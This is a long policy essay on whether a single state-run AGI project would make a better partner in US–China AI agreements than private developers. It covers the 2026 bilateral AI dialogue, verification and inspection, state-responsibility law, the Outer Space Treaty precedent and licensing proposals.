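# A Single National AGI Project as a Partner in International AI Agreements

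## What a national AGI project is, and what an AI agreement would need

A national AGI project is a single program, owned or directed by a state, that does all of that country's most advanced AI development. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Some people who work on AI policy argue that rival states would find it easier to negotiate with a country, monitor it and verify its compliance if it had such a project instead of leaving the work to a group of private firms.

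People disagree about whether a single national AGI project would make international AI agreements easier. Supporters say that one program has one chain of command and a short list of sites, so a foreign government knows who made the promise and which sites to inspect. Sceptics reply that treaties can bind private developers just as well, because governments already sign agreements about what their industries may do and enforce them through domestic law. Others think state ownership makes agreements harder, since states guard their own strategic programs closely and a government that ran the project would also report on its own compliance.

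This argument is still hypothetical, because at the end of 2026 neither the United States nor China, the two countries the debate is mostly about, publicly runs such a project. Both rely on companies, and their governments have still begun, hesitantly, to talk to each other about AI risks.

### Degrees of state involvement

People use the phrase "nationalising AI" for arrangements that have little in common. The list below orders them roughly from least to most state control.

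| Arrangement | What the state has | Who chooses which models to train | A national AGI project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private firms | The power to make rules and punish breaches | Each firm | No |
| Government shareholdings | Part of the firms' stock, perhaps with board seats or vetoes | Each firm's management, as a rule | No |
| Contracted consortium | A contract that pays several firms to pursue a common goal | The firms, within the contract's terms | Only if the state directs it and the firms give up frontier work outside it |
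| Merged project under state direction | Authority over one joint program, whoever owns the chips | State officials | Yes |
| Full state ownership | The program, its people and its data centres | State officials | Yes, if no private firm works at the same level |

A national AGI project has to do *all* of the country's most advanced AI work. If a government built a wholly owned laboratory with enormous data centres while private companies trained models just as good, it would not have a national AGI project. A rival state would still have to worry about the companies.

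Ownership and direction can also be separate. The US Department of Energy owns nuclear weapons laboratories but pays contractors to run them, and a government at war can direct a factory in which it holds no shares. Direction matters more for an agreement, because the value of a government's promise that nobody in the country will start a certain kind of training run depends largely on its power to stop one.

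Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reports that President Donald Trump said in June that the government might take direct equity stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a few days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case from the left. The pressure behind the idea was domestic, as parts of Trump's own base had spent months attacking AI companies over lost jobs and the power that a few unelected technologists had gathered.

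If the government took stakes in three AI companies, they would still race each other and choose their own training runs. The government might gain some information if the shares came with board seats. It would also gain a financial interest in the companies' growth, which might concern a foreign negotiator.

### Who builds frontier AI now

A frontier developer is an organisation, private or public, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The leading American ones, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, are all companies. Officials speak of them almost as national assets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that "they are our shield against SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). SI is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

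Washington would find it awkward to negotiate over AI defences that private companies own, and its formal control over those companies is limited. It controls where advanced chips may go. Trump also says he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and he has announced penalties for those that try (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). But the government seems to lack clear authority to halt a dangerous model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a call for that power from the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, which suggests that no agency already has it.

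Informal influence is harder to measure. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November, after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He returned to the job eleven days later, and Lau and colleagues report that Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed the directors to reinstate him. A president who can reverse a board's decision about its chief executive has real leverage over private firms, but this case involved lobbying over a single appointment. A foreign state could hardly write that kind of influence into a treaty as a guarantee that no American company will train a forbidden model.

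China's leading developers are companies too. Alibaba and Tencent are large listed firms, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are younger private ones. The Chinese state has more control over them than the US government has over American developers. Chinese rules require companies to file public-facing generative AI services with regulators, and a 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. Outsiders therefore disagree about how private these firms are. The Pentagon has put both Tencent and Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies, while the US Commerce Department had by May 2026 approved 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped by then. Even with this government oversight, the companies compete with one another and do not form a single program.

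Some of China's AI capacity is outside China. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. A US Commerce Department rule of 16 November aims to stop the renting. But if the forecast is roughly right, a Chinese promise that covered only sites on Chinese soil would miss a large part of the computing power Chinese developers use, whether they were private firms or one state project.

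### What an agreement could limit

The most discussed candidate for restriction is large-scale training. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, counted in operations (FLOP) or in specialised chips. An agreement could forbid training runs above a set number of operations, or allow them only after notice to the other parties. A numerical limit is attractive because it is clear. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The drawback is that training methods improve, so in a few years a run below the limit may produce a better model than a run above it does today.

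Automated AI research would be harder for an agreement to cover. The worry is that AI systems will do most of the work of building their successors, with little human involvement, and that progress will then outrun anyone's ability to check it. In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of such work, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. A treaty would have to define when a coding assistant becomes an automated researcher. It would also have to account for research that runs on the same chips as ordinary commercial work, since an observer could learn little about that research by counting chips.

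An agreement could also restrict how people use AI models rather than the models themselves. The American and Chinese presidents have been most specific about military uses. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes. Two years later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed more broadly that AI should not take major military actions autonomously.

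### Declare, monitor, inspect, judge, respond

Any agreement that the parties intend to check needs the same sequence of steps, whatever it limits. Suppose, for example, that two states agree that nobody under their jurisdiction will train a model above a compute threshold without telling the other state.

Each state begins with a declaration, a formal statement of the sites, materials and activities that the agreement covers. For AI, it would list large data centres, their chips and the big training runs that developers plan. A government with a national project can get this information from its own staff, whereas one whose AI comes from private firms has to collect it from them under a law that requires them to answer.

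An agreement would also need monitoring, which means gathering information on what a party does. States can do some of this without the other party's cooperation, using their own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms control treaties call national technical means. A satellite can pick out a very large data centre, but it is much harder to tell what the chips inside are computing.

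The best-known system of routine inspections is the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any site, which one party demands because it suspects another of a violation. Hosts dislike both kinds because inspectors may learn unrelated secrets. This concern applies with some force to AI, since an inspector who came to count chips might leave with trade secrets or information that could help someone steal a model. Managed access rules try to address this by letting inspectors answer their question while unrelated secrets stay covered. States also ask for national security exemptions, which let them keep some activities or sites outside a rule or an inspection altogether. A wide enough exemption can leave the rest of the agreement with little effect.

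Verification means using monitoring, declarations and inspections together to judge whether a party is keeping its promises. People often confuse it with monitoring, which only supplies evidence, and that evidence is rarely conclusive. For example, an unexplained jump in a data centre's power use might come from a secret training run or a popular new chatbot.

The last step is the response to suspected cheating. A state can ask for an explanation, suspend its own obligations, impose trade penalties or leave the agreement. If nobody expects any of these responses, the earlier steps do little to deter cheating. Negotiators want a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be difficult or would harm the state that made it.

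At each of these steps the treaty partner, meaning the party whose promises the others rely on and whose conduct they check, is a state. A company such as OpenAI cannot sign a treaty with China. When private firms do the training, their government promises to control them, and a rival has to judge whether that government's laws are strong enough and will be enforced. A state that does the training itself promises to control its own conduct. The three camps' basic disagreement is about which of these promises a rival has more reason to believe.

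### The US–China dialogue of 2026

So far, the United States and China have done little more than agree to talk about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that official discussions lapsed after 2024 and resumed in May 2026, when a summit in Beijing produced an agreement to launch new talks on AI safety. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the first round in September, which was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

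Later that month Xi visited the White House, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next exchange due by November, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The channel resembles a limited version of the declaration step. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November that public statements left open who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert. On the American side, companies also own the models, so the government can pass on a warning only if it learns of the incident, from the company or by some other route.

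Trump's own position shifted. While his officials were negotiating in September, he was rejecting AI guardrails in public, and by 2 October, within days of the summit, he had turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 20 November, after another meeting with Xi, he announced that they would do "joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that he did not say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Two turns in about eight weeks would make any negotiating partner cautious. They had nothing to do with how many companies build American AI, and the same president would presumably direct a national project.

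The November meeting took place on the 19th in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Its most concrete reported result is the understanding on military AI, and the evidence for it is largely Bessent's television interview the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found the pledge in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, as Centrum.cz reports it, says the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention limits on military systems. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major. Each state made this promise about its own forces, so private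 firms were not an obstacle, yet it still lacks every step from declaration onwards. It was also only days old and apparently verbal, so it is weak evidence about what states can do when they try.

The dialogue was a separate event, which the leaders' meeting was meant to advance. In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says the two governments confirmed 27 November for the next round. It remains unclear whether the round took place that day and, if so, what it produced.

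The AI talks are part of the trade mechanism, so they are negotiated alongside tariffs, minerals and chips. Bessent leads the American side, and his Treasury Department, with the National Security Council, directed and wrote the chip rule of 16 November, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's commerce ministry says the rule violates understandings between Trump and Xi. It has nevertheless extended its pause on some mineral export curbs, so the trade truce was holding in late November. The two leaders plan to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Because the AI talks depend on this truce, a dispute over gallium or Boeing orders could stall them.

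### The White House Accord and the midterms

At home, the administration has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September, six of them (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) agreed to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to an India Narrative analysis relayed by the Indian news agency IANS. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board-level committee to track fixes. Trump called it morally binding.

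The deadlines were set later. After meeting the signatories on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date. It lists SpaceX where the September reports listed xAI.

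The accord is a weak basis for an international promise. A company can leave it without breaking any law, and it gives the government no inspectors of its own, so what the United States could tell China about these firms would depend heavily on what the firms and the auditors they hire chose to disclose. The audits could still be useful later, because the government could use an auditor's records from a year of checking a company's controls to draw up a declaration if Congress ever required one.

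That became more likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. It is unclear what the new majority will do. Committee leaders are already lobbying against a select panel on AI that would take over some of their work. Much of the activity concerns regulating companies. Trahan's bill would expand incident reporting, and members of both parties want chip export limits in the annual defence bill. Some Democrats want to go much further, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

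Trump told the Shenzhen summit's audience that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. He could still sign an executive agreement with Xi on his own authority. A treaty under the Constitution needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend, which is eleven more than the Democrats will have.

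## The case for one state project as a treaty partner

Suppose the United States and China each had a single national AGI project and wanted to agree that neither would train a model above some compute threshold. Someone who thinks such projects make good treaty partners could argue as follows:

1. One authority on each side can accept the limit for the whole country.
2. An order to stop binds everyone in the country who builds frontier models.
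3. The rival has one set of records and sites to ask about.
4. No private owner can turn inspectors away by pleading trade secrets or property rights.
5. A forbidden training run is plainly the state's own act, so the government cannot blame a company for it.
6. Officials on both sides hold comparable powers, and because they all work under classification they can discuss sensitive matters.

People assume this argument more often than they argue for it, and a full defence is hard to find in print. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, compares a single American-led project with several competing ones on racing, the concentration of power and information security. It concludes, very tentatively, that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good. It does not consider whether a rival would find one project easier to deal with.

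The nearest thing to a direct defence is a reader's comment under a repost of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*. The reader suggested that a single project may be much easier to stop than many, because fewer people need convincing that a pause is a good idea, and a reply agreed. The reader also pointed out that a government could pause many projects at once by regulating them all heavily. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that deliberately argues only against centralisation, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on safety standards. Neither remark is about a foreign government, so the six steps are a reconstruction of what people seem to have in mind.

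### What the advocates want a project for

People who campaign for a national project mostly want it to win a race. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes the passage as a sign that Washington may seek more control over AI. The Commission recommended reaching AGI before China does, so it would be strange to cite it in support of the treaty-partner claim.

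Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024, in "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that some form of it would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a joint venture between cloud companies, AI labs and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than literal nationalisation. His main reasons were security against Chinese espionage and what he calls a "sane chain of command", because he thinks no chief executive or nonprofit board should control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

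Aschenbrenner wants a US-led nonproliferation regime modelled on Atoms for Peace (the 1950s American offer to share civilian nuclear technology), the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on dangerous uses. Although this is an international agreement, it does not clearly support the treaty-partner claim, because he does not offer to let the other countries inspect the American project or limit what it builds.

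In an earlier chapter of Situational Awareness, he calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would decisively win, when Chinese leaders would have no better option than to accept. The project would then be a way to enforce terms on others. Chinese negotiators who accepted this description would have good reason to try to stop the project before the United States reached that point.

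For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how a government-backed project might work. They concluded that the project would have to keep a substantial lead and delay China's progress. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. They still recommend that the project fund "trustless" treaty enforcement, using chips with built-in monitoring so that each side could check the other's compliance without relying on its word. They want to keep the option of a treaty open, but a treaty is not their reason for wanting the project.

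*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in the policy journal *The Cairo Review*, criticizes Anthropic for conflating the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. The criticism also applies to a national project. China might welcome American safety rules, but it has no obvious reason to help preserve an American lead, so a project whose founders wanted both would have trouble persuading Beijing that a proposed limit was only about safety.

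None of this refutes the six-step argument. A project that a government set up to win a race might still be a convenient negotiating partner later. But the advocates' support for a project is not evidence for the treaty-partner claim, so each step has to be judged on its merits.

### Saying yes, and ordering a stop

Every state already has someone who can agree to a treaty on its behalf. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, names the United States and China as the initial members of its governing council and keeps the number of parties small so that they can act quickly. The United States would be one party under this draft regardless of how many frontier developers it had.

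A single state project could make a negotiator's commitments more credible. If an American official accepted a compute threshold today, the government would have to find legal authority to enforce it, probably against lobbying and lawsuits from the companies. If the government ran all frontier training, the president could accept the limit and direct the project's managers to observe it. This advantage would matter most for an informal executive agreement, because a formal treaty would still need the Senate's consent.

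The official who agrees to a treaty would probably not come from the project, though. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI development, but she has designed safety features for a centralised project. She would give an expert board legal authority to halt training and deliberately exclude it from decisions about whether and how to negotiate with adversaries after a halt. The wider policy establishment and a separate geopolitics division would make those decisions. A Chinese negotiator would therefore face much the same foreign-policy officials as now, but those officials would have better control over AI development at home.

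The order to stop is where I think a neutral observer would find the case strongest.

 

Competing firms each have a reason to keep training until they are sure the others have stopped, so a government has to halt all of them at once. Washington seems to lack clear legal power to do that. A single project removes the domestic competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any worried staff member trigger a short pause, require more senior approval for a longer one, and make the technical teams show that training was safe before it resumed. She designed these rules for accidents, but managers could also use them to keep a treaty promise.

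The order would bind every developer only if the government made sure that nobody was building outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the US government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to take up so much computing power that nobody else could attempt a frontier training run. The Act lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts. She adds that lawyers and policy experts dispute whether this use of the Act would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

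China has a different difficulty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how an AI treaty could fail there, points out that Chinese regulators are not independent, so labs and local officials could gradually press them to adjust or sidestep the treaty's rules. Merging the labs into one state program would remove the private firms but leave the local officials, who might have their own reasons to keep a large data centre busy. Central ownership probably helps, but Beijing would still depend on local officials to carry out its orders.

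A government must also be willing to pause AI development. Forethought's researchers suggest that if the United States centralised development to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. A rival would care about that willingness at least as much as about the formal power to halt.

The stop order may not need a state project at all. In the comments on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one critic argued that if regulators decide who can train which models, when and by what methods, that is effectively centralisation. A co-author disagreed and kept the word for a world in which only one project does the initial large-scale training. This distinction matters a lot for the concentration of power, but much less to a foreign government, which wants to know whether a single office can halt every large training run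 in the country. An office that licensed private data centres could do that as well as one that owned them, if its licences were strict and it enforced them.

### Records, secrets and property

A government can only declare what it knows, and Harris and Harris found that the American government knows little about its own frontier developers. A former researcher told them, "The government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". Officials and researchers also complained that some labs' policy teams filter what reaches Washington. American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, but Chinese intelligence services face no such restriction, so the Harrises think Beijing may sometimes know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest work. Most of these accounts are anonymous, and people unhappy with their employers may be over-represented.

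State managers would see the work directly, not through company policy teams. But Harris and Harris also want officials to have direct, protected channels to technical researchers whether or not a national project goes ahead. Those channels would give officials some of the same access without a change of ownership.

The rival also needs to believe that the declared project is the only one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that without early agreements against secrecy, countries may not trust each other to have no undetectable AI projects, and raises the idea of prohibiting data centres on submarines or in bunkers. Having one official project does little to ease this distrust, because a state that can build a very large program also has the money, security services and legal powers to hide a smaller one.

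The size of a declared project offers some reassurance that a state is not hiding another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reasons that the larger the investments in a "CERN for AI", a joint international laboratory named after the European particle physics centre, the less likely it is that a participant could hide a project of similar size. This applies only partly to national projects. If China's declared project visibly used most of the country's advanced chips, a hidden project of the same size would be implausible, but an outsider would first need a good estimate of how many chips China has, including smuggled ones and those it rents abroad. A national project also lacks the foreign staff who would work inside a joint laboratory.

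Advocates of a single project explain their claim about trade secrets and property less fully than their other claims. The argument would be that a private developer can object to an inspector seeing its model designs, or ask a court for protection or compensation. If the state owned the data centres and the models, nobody would be left to bring such a claim.

This works only under full ownership, and the best-known proposals stop well short of that. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would keep the cloud companies and labs as partners, and he expects them to develop civilian products for profit once the initial danger has passed. Harris and Harris report that most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. They would limit the responsible department to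 supervision and to monitoring security and the chain of command. In reply to a reader of *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis of how Washington might steer AI labs, one co-author wrote that the government could achieve its national security goals with little or no ownership. If so, the companies would still have property to protect during inspections.

Under full ownership, the state would have its own secrets to protect. If a company objects to a foreign inspection, the government can pass a law to override it, but nobody inside the country can override the government's own objection. This step in the argument therefore depends on a state being more willing to open its own most sensitive program to inspectors than to open a private company's. That is doubtful, since many advocates want a state project precisely because it would keep secrets better than private firms do.

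### Who answers for a breach, and who talks

When a company breaks a treaty limit, its government can claim that it did not know. The rival would find this claim hard to judge, because a government that had quietly encouraged the company would say much the same thing. The excuse would be less plausible for a forbidden training run inside a national project, which should make a government more careful about allowing one.

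A government with a single state project would have less room to blame others for a violation, but it could still blame a faction or a rogue manager. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project prepare for an attempted power grab by its own members, and Harris and Harris worry that automated research could leave a lab's most advanced work under the control of a few people, or even one. Supporters of a single project also tend to overlook that when a private firm cheats, its government can punish the firm, apologise and preserve the treaty, whereas a government that has to admit to its own violation may prefer to deny everything or withdraw.

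Knowing who cheated only helps if there is time to respond. Aschenbrenner's main objection to a safety treaty is that "breakout", in which one party suddenly races past the agreed limits, would be too easy. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals but each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overturn the balance by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in superintelligence gave a decisive advantage, a rival could know exactly who cheated and still lose. This argument depends on his view that progress near AGI will be extremely fast, which many people dispute. If progress is slower, clear responsibility would be more useful.

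The argument that national projects would make it easier for officials to talk assumes that both countries have one. If only the United States did, its director might negotiate with a Chinese official who supervised several competing companies, and the mismatch would be reversed. Bessent and He Lifeng already lead the AI talks without a national project on either side, so rank is not the present obstacle. But Bessent lacks first-hand knowledge of the models, which project staff could give him.

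Classification is of limited help in international talks, because a clearance lets an American official hear American secrets but not share them with a Chinese counterpart. The scientists who knew most about the project might therefore be the least free to discuss it. Hastings-Woodhouse's design accounts for this by putting the team that develops verification technology outside the core project, perhaps in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The team's work is less sensitive than the models, so people with lower clearances could do it. The separation would also make it easier to work with other countries.

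Her geopolitics division comes closest to the role that supporters of the claim have in mind. It would track Chinese progress and write detailed plans for crises, and it would be independent of the developers so that nobody could exaggerate the Chinese threat to justify moving faster. One plan covers an American pause after the project discovers a catastrophic risk. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally give it verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and start work on a nonproliferation treaty. A government could do this more quickly if it already held the evidence, but it could also use a private lab's evidence if the law required the lab to hand it over.

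An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and proposes that the United States and China jointly establish and run the world's best AI research lab, so that both obtain transformative AI at the same time. This would solve the problem of mismatched officials, since they would be colleagues. But a joint lab is an alternative to two national projects, and it would require far more trust than a compute threshold.

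### Two meanings of "accountable"

Supporters often say that a state project would be more accountable than a private company. This can mean that the project answers to its own government and public, with legislators, courts, auditors and voters able to demand an explanation and respond if it is inadequate. It can also mean that the project answers to a foreign treaty partner, a rival state with a right to ask questions, send inspectors or suspend its own obligations.

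Most of the literature is about the project's accountability to Americans. Aschenbrenner suggests requiring Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, and recalls that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a board with statutory powers and a specialised inspector general. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want AI models that reflect democratic values instead of corporate profits.

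Harris and Harris discuss foreigners mainly as an audience for the project. They want its leaders to answer to elected representatives, as the military does, and argue that visible democratic oversight would win over other countries if a race forced them to choose sides. A footnote adds that credible oversight would also help the United States exploit instability inside the Chinese Communist Party, an argument unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

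The two kinds of accountability can reinforce each other. Opposition legislators, whistleblowers and auditors all have reasons to expose a government that breaks its word, and a rival can read what they publish. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and that the reports become public within 60 days, without material that could threaten national security. But the omitted material would probably include most of what China wanted to know, such as the size of recent training runs and what the models could do.

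A state can also be accountable to foreign governments without being accountable to its own citizens, or the reverse. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in countries whose citizens have no real say over their government. Conversely, a congressional committee could question an American project's managers every week in closed session without any Chinese official learning what they said. Voters might even punish a president for letting Chinese inspectors in. The draft in *An International Agreement* addresses foreign accountability directly by supporting independent efforts by the United States and China to verify each other's compliance. Both governments would have to consent to that arrangement, whoever owned the data centres.

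## The case that treaties can bind private developers

People who think a treaty can work with private developers point out that a rival government already has a single counterpart, because governments, not companies, sign treaties. The rival needs to know whether that government can make its companies comply. Governments do this routinely in other industries. Airlines and chemical plants, for example, operate under domestic laws that exist partly because their governments signed international agreements.

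### Which acts count as the state's own

The law of state responsibility, the international rules on when a state answers for a breach, treats officials and private people differently. A state answers for its official bodies, such as ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers shot a French national after failing to extort money from him. The commission that heard the claim held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their official status.

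A state is responsible for the conduct of its companies and citizens only if it instructed them, or directed or controlled the operation in question. The International Court of Justice applied this test strictly when Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, a rebel force that Washington funded. The court held that money and general influence were not enough, and that Nicaragua had to prove the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed abuses.

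If a treaty provided only that the United States would not train models above a compute threshold, and an American company secretly trained one, the United States would probably not have breached that promise unless the government had directed the training run.

The law of state responsibility seems to favour a national project, since a forbidden training run there would be the state's own act. But much depends on how the government sets the project up. International law generally treats a company as separate from its owner, even when the owner is a state. When Iran's national oil company seized some property, an international tribunal declined to treat the seizure as Iran's act, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to order it. A government that housed its national project in a state-owned corporation could try the same defence, though it would struggle if officials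 were choosing the training runs.

Negotiators can also deal with the problem in the text, because a state can make promises about what other people do. Consider three ways of wording the same limit:

- "The parties shall not train models above the threshold." A company's secret run breaches nothing unless the state was behind it.
- "Each party shall take all necessary measures to prevent such training under its jurisdiction." The state is in breach if it was careless, for instance because it never inspected the company, but the rival has to show the carelessness.
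- "Each party is responsible for any such training under its jurisdiction, whoever does it." Any run above the threshold is a breach, whatever the government knew.

The last wording gives a rival the most, and it does not require the state to own anything. The government could not use its domestic law as an excuse either. After the First World War, Germany cited its own neutrality orders when it refused to let a ship called the *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that those orders could not override the Treaty of Versailles. By the same reasoning, the United States could not excuse a forbidden run by saying that Congress had never given it the power to stop one.

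### How states took responsibility for private space companies

Space law has used the broadest of these wordings since the 1960s. In 1962 the Soviet Union submitted draft principles on outer space to the United Nations. One would have allowed only states to operate there. *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Kolosov, 1997) lists it among three Soviet proposals that other countries did not accept. The United States, meanwhile, was chartering a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, to enter the satellite business.

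The eventual compromise, Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty*, allowed companies to operate in space but made states internationally responsible for all national space activities, both governmental and private. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. According to UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space affairs, states are also liable for damage their space objects cause. SpaceX, for example, needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch from American soil. The Soviet Union had wanted to keep companies out of space altogether, but Russia legalised private commercial space activity in 1993, as Kolosov notes.

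An AI treaty could copy Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty almost word for word. That would settle who is responsible for a company's training run, but it would not help anyone detect the run. Other countries can see a rocket launch from far away, but from outside, a training run looks much like any other heavy use of a data centre. The states that wrote the 1967 treaty also had less to fear from private companies, which could not have upset the military balance at the time.

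### What a licensing law for AI would contain

Arms control treaties also require states to pass laws. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state to do, and must back the ban with criminal penalties. The penalties must extend to the state's citizens abroad. An AI treaty would also need to cover companies abroad, since Chinese developers rent computing power in other countries.

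Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes rules that could fill in such a law. They would grow in stages out of requirements that American companies faced at the time:

- **Licensing.** A company would first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later it would have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as the operator of a nuclear power plant does, and eventually it would need approval before starting.
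- **Reporting.** Companies would report their large data centres and any large computing jobs they ran for foreign customers. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor would learn this without seeing what the chip was computing.
- **Inspection.** Regulators would visit data centres to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the usage reports were accurate.
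- **Penalties.** The government would halt runs that broke the rules, sanction the companies responsible, and could stop them from accumulating advanced chips.

Belfield thinks this is feasible because international rules could focus on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, while each sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good has six to 59 manufacturers. He says the scheme assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous, concentrated computing power. If developers learned to spread training across many small sites, or to get the same results with far fewer chips, regulators would have many more companies to watch.

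He would also have an International AI Agency monitor the national regimes, and any country whose regime it had not certified would be banned from importing advanced chips. Independent monitoring would directly address a rival's doubts about whether another government's laws are any good. The ban would put pressure on most countries, but it would do little to the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and China has already spent years adapting to export controls.

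The hardest part for Washington would be passing the law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could seek help from their consulate, and it ordered a review of their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that neither the judgment nor the president's order bound Texas without legislation from Congress, and Texas executed Medellín, one of the prisoners, a few months later. The United States remained responsible to Mexico, but that did not prevent the execution. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for a licensing statute before relying on an American promise. An executive order would be a poor substitute because a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did in January 2025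 with the Biden order behind the early reporting rules.

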